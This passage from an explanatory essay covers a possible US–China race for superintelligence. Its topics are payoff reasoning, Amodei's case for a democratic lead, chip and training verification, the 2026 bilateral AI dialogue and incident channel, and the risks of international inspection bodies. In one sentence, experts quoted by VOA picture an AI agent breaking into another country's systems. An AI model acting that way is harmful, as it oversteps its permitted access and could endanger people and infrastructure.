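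But the other country may respond to what it sees its rival do. Suppose China is 90% likely to race if the United States does, and 50% likely if it doesn't. Racing then gives the United States an expected payoff of 1.3 (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1), while holding back gives it 1.5 (0.5 × 3). With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever it lowers the chance that China races by more than about 33 percentage points. The exact threshold means little, because the original argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. But the case against racing depends heavily on whether each country can see that the other has slowed down.

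### The case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is one of the best-known defenders of a democratic lead in AI. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead, limit its opponents' access to chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. He worries that if democracies hold back, an authoritarian state may reach powerful AI first and use it to control its own people and perhaps those of other countries.

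Amodei's 2026 essays add limits on how democracies should use AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he says in the January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that they should use it for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He warns about swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategic advisers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he proposes that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation. He also wants the American government to be able to block the release of dangerous models.

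Amodei has a strong point if an authoritarian government is close behind and nobody can check whether it has slowed down. Unilateral restraint could then give that government the lead, and most people would rather a decisive lead went to a government that has to face courts and elections.

Aschenbrenner adds that a country well ahead could spend part of its lead on making AI safe. Rendall and his co-authors reply that the country would have to want to do this, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. They also doubt that China would let the United States pull ahead without responding, and point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. They note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies, which have an interest in it.

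Both sides would presumably prefer an agreement that China kept. A reader of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong critique of Amodei's January essay, asked what evidence might persuade China to stop, and suggested that none may exist until somebody builds a seriously misaligned system, which would leave very little time to negotiate.

### What inspectors could check

To trust the United States, a rival would have to believe that the powerful AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help dominate it, and that the United States has no others. Both are hard to prove because they are claims that something is absent.

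Chips are the easiest part to check, because few factories make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Suppose a country registered a million chips and secretly moved 1% of them. If inspectors checked on 300 chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). But this works only for registered chips. To find unregistered ones, inspectors would need factory records, electricity data and probably the right to visit unregistered sites.

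Finding out what the chips have been doing is harder. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips could save occasional copies of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training, rather than the whole run, and see whether the results matched the saved copies. They would need access to data and methods that companies guard closely, and might run the checks on computers that both countries trusted.

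The abilities of a finished model are harder still to verify. A test can show that a model can design a weapon, but a model that fails the test may still be able to design one. The owner could also retrain the model after the inspectors leave. Chips with built-in limits might eventually prevent this, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

Better algorithms would gradually make any limit on chips less useful. Suppose they cut the computing power needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds each year. A system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, few enough to fit in an ordinary-looking building. Rendall and his co-authors expect that in the long run people could build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Monitoring could therefore work for some years, perhaps long enough to build defences, but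 it would not be a permanent guarantee.

They think joint safety research has better prospects. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither wanted the other to lose control of its bombs. Governments have the same reason to share methods for controlling AI. But those methods would also help a ruler who wanted perfectly obedient police and soldiers.

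### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who think it might cover an AI agent that broke into the other country's systems, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to share.

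In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said work on the dialogue had begun. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as expecting the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

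These steps could help keep an accident from starting a war, but they neither let the two countries inspect each other's chips or models nor limit how far ahead either may get. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow, VOA reported. He said China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so inspections seem unlikely soon.

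Patell and Guest would not expect talks like these to prove restraint, but regular meetings could help each side notice when the other's intentions are changing. Officials who already know one another could also negotiate stronger measures faster if a crisis made them urgent.

### Who would control the inspectors

An international body strong enough to stop the United States or China from dominating the world would itself be extremely powerful. Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, imagines shared institutions that monitor advanced AI and can shut down dangerous systems remotely. He fears that a totalitarian group might capture them, perhaps slowly and without force. No outside state could then resist the group, which is why Caplan considers world government so dangerous. Clare says he doesn't know how to weigh this risk against the catastrophes these institutions might prevent.

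Governments have already misused much weaker institutions. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Several autocracies have used Interpol's international wanted notices to pursue critics who had fled abroad. Both cases show how a government can use a shared institution for its own purposes without formally taking it over.

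A sensible precaution is to separate inspection from force. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts uranium and reports cheating, but it has no army or bombs. An AI agency could likewise inspect chips without owning many of them, and leave any decision to shut down a system to several governments that distrust one another. Anyone who captured such an agency could leak secrets or ignore violations, but could not use it to conquer others.

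The drawback of a weak agency is that it can't stop a determined state. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors could warn other countries that the leading state was breaking its promises, but those countries would still have to act. A single international project with a monopoly on advanced AI could enforce its rules much more effectively, but it would also be much more dangerous in the wrong hands. The weaker agency seems the better choice unless such a monopoly turns out to be the only way to control AI.

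Neither inspections nor an agreement based on sovereignty would do much for people living under a dictator. Inspectors looking for attempts to dominate other countries would have little reason to examine domestic surveillance, and the agreement would leave such surveillance to each government. A ruler could comply fully with the agreement and still use AI to make his rule permanent.
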